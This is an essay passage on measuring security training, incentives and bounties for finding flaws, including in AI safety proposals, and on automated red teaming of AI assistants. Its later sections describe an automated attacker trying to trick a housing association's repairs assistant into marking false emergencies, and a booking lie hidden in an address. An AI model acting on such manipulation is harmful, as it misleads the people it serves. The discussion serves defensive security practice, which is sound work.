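Most organisations don't know whether their security training works. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) cites a survey of over 1,500 security professionals in 91 countries, in which fewer than 7% said they had a framework of metrics for their awareness programme. Such programmes are mainly for ordinary employees, but courses for developers have the same problem.

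A questionnaire at the end of a course is easy to collect, but its results are hard to interpret. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked people how relevant they considered security to machine learning, whether they had encountered a security problem in a project, and whether they kept up with new threats. The answers record opinions and experience, but someone can consider security extremely relevant and still be unable to find a flaw. Scandariato and colleagues' students, for example, thought STRIDE was fairly easy but missed most of the threats.

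A better test would give systems with known flaws to two groups, before and after one of them takes the course. Suppose both groups find six of 20 planted flaws at the start. Afterwards, the trained group finds ten in a new system and the other group finds nine. The untrained group found three more just from taking the test a second time, so the course probably accounts for only one of the four additional flaws the trained group found.

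The test should also count false alarms, because a course that makes people suspicious of everything could raise both figures. It should include a kind of system that the course didn't cover and take place some months later, when participants are focused on deadlines again. Even this test wouldn't show whether people look for flaws without being told to, which Naiakshina and colleagues measured. Researchers could test that by asking participants to build something without mentioning security.

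### Who gets credit for finding flaws

Elspood found that the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation's software had was support from its leaders, mainly through incentives. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect report without fixing the defect. Paying leaders bonuses for low defect rates and quick repairs also helped. But such bonuses can encourage an organisation to stop looking for defects, since that is the easiest way to report few of them.

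Companies themselves may have too little to lose. Elspood gives the example of TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered.

A reader of *Security Mindset* saw a related problem among people who propose ways to make advanced AI safe. Whoever succeeded would become famous, so these people have a reason to overlook flaws in their own proposals. Critics who point out the flaws mostly annoy them. The critics don't gain much respect from other researchers, who expect most proposals to be easy to break. The reader had struggled to get detailed criticism and had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their view, but nobody had tried to claim it.

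The failed offer is weak evidence for this theory. It appeared only on the reader's profile page, and another participant said they hadn't known about it. Elspood thought a public leaderboard with a steady supply of bounties would attract more people than one person's isolated offer. Elspood also pointed out that Yudkowsky had built much of his reputation by breaking other people's proposals.

Software companies already pay bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They can start with small rewards and raise them once the easy flaws are gone. Elspood doubts that, with a million-dollar bounty, more than a few complicated programs could go a year without a payout. A large reward that nobody claims is some evidence that the system is sound.

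How much evidence an unclaimed bounty provides depends on who is looking. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. If bounty hunters would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time, an unclaimed bounty lowers the chance of a flaw to 17%. If so few people look that they would find it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 49%. The reader's idea of a leaderboard showing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken has the same weakness, unless it also shows how many people have tried to break each one.

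Most bounties pay only for a working attack, as the slogan about proofs of concept recommends. This filters out imaginary threats, but it also excludes people who can see a flaw in a design that nobody has built yet. Elspood proposed paying for each flaw found in a design review, and the reader suggested accepting a rough description of how something might fail. Another participant was open to attacking the reader's proposals if the reader did the same in return. That exchange requires no money and would give both of them practice in proposing and attacking.

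### What automated attacks leave for people to learn

In automated red teaming, a program invents and refines the attacks, as in the searches by Nasr and colleagues. Developers therefore have less need to learn how to reword a prompt injection repeatedly, though the human contestants in that study still found attacks that the search missed.

Developers have more need to learn how to define a successful attack. Suppose the housing association runs an automated attacker that scores a point whenever the repairs assistant marks a job as an emergency. The attacker may soon produce a plausible report of a burst pipe. The assistant would be right to treat that as an emergency, so the attacker would score without finding a flaw. Because the attacker can't define the difference between a tenant who manipulates the assistant and one who describes a real emergency, the developers have to specify it.

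They also have to choose what the attacker may change. A program that only rewrites messages won't find the trick with the former partner, because the words in that booking are ordinary and the lie is in the address. A successful search may return 500 texts that all exploit one assumption, and a team learns little by blocking them one by one. When a search fails, the team has to consider whether a real attacker would have more attempts or better information. As the attack on Hugging Face showed, people who use capable agents to look for vulnerabilities need to know how to contain those agents.

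Security work is already dividing along these lines. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with people who monitor organisations' networks for attacks. One participant's flowchart of the job marks in green the steps that a language model assists with. A team that builds AI systems could draw a similar chart of its own security work and train people mainly to do the unmarked steps and check the marked ones.

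People can't check an automated attacker well if they have never attacked anything themselves, but the easy flaws that beginners used to practise on are the first ones a program will find. A team could ask its trainees to spend an hour attacking a new feature before they see the program's results. They can then study the flaws they missed, and any flaw that only they found may point to a channel the program never tried.
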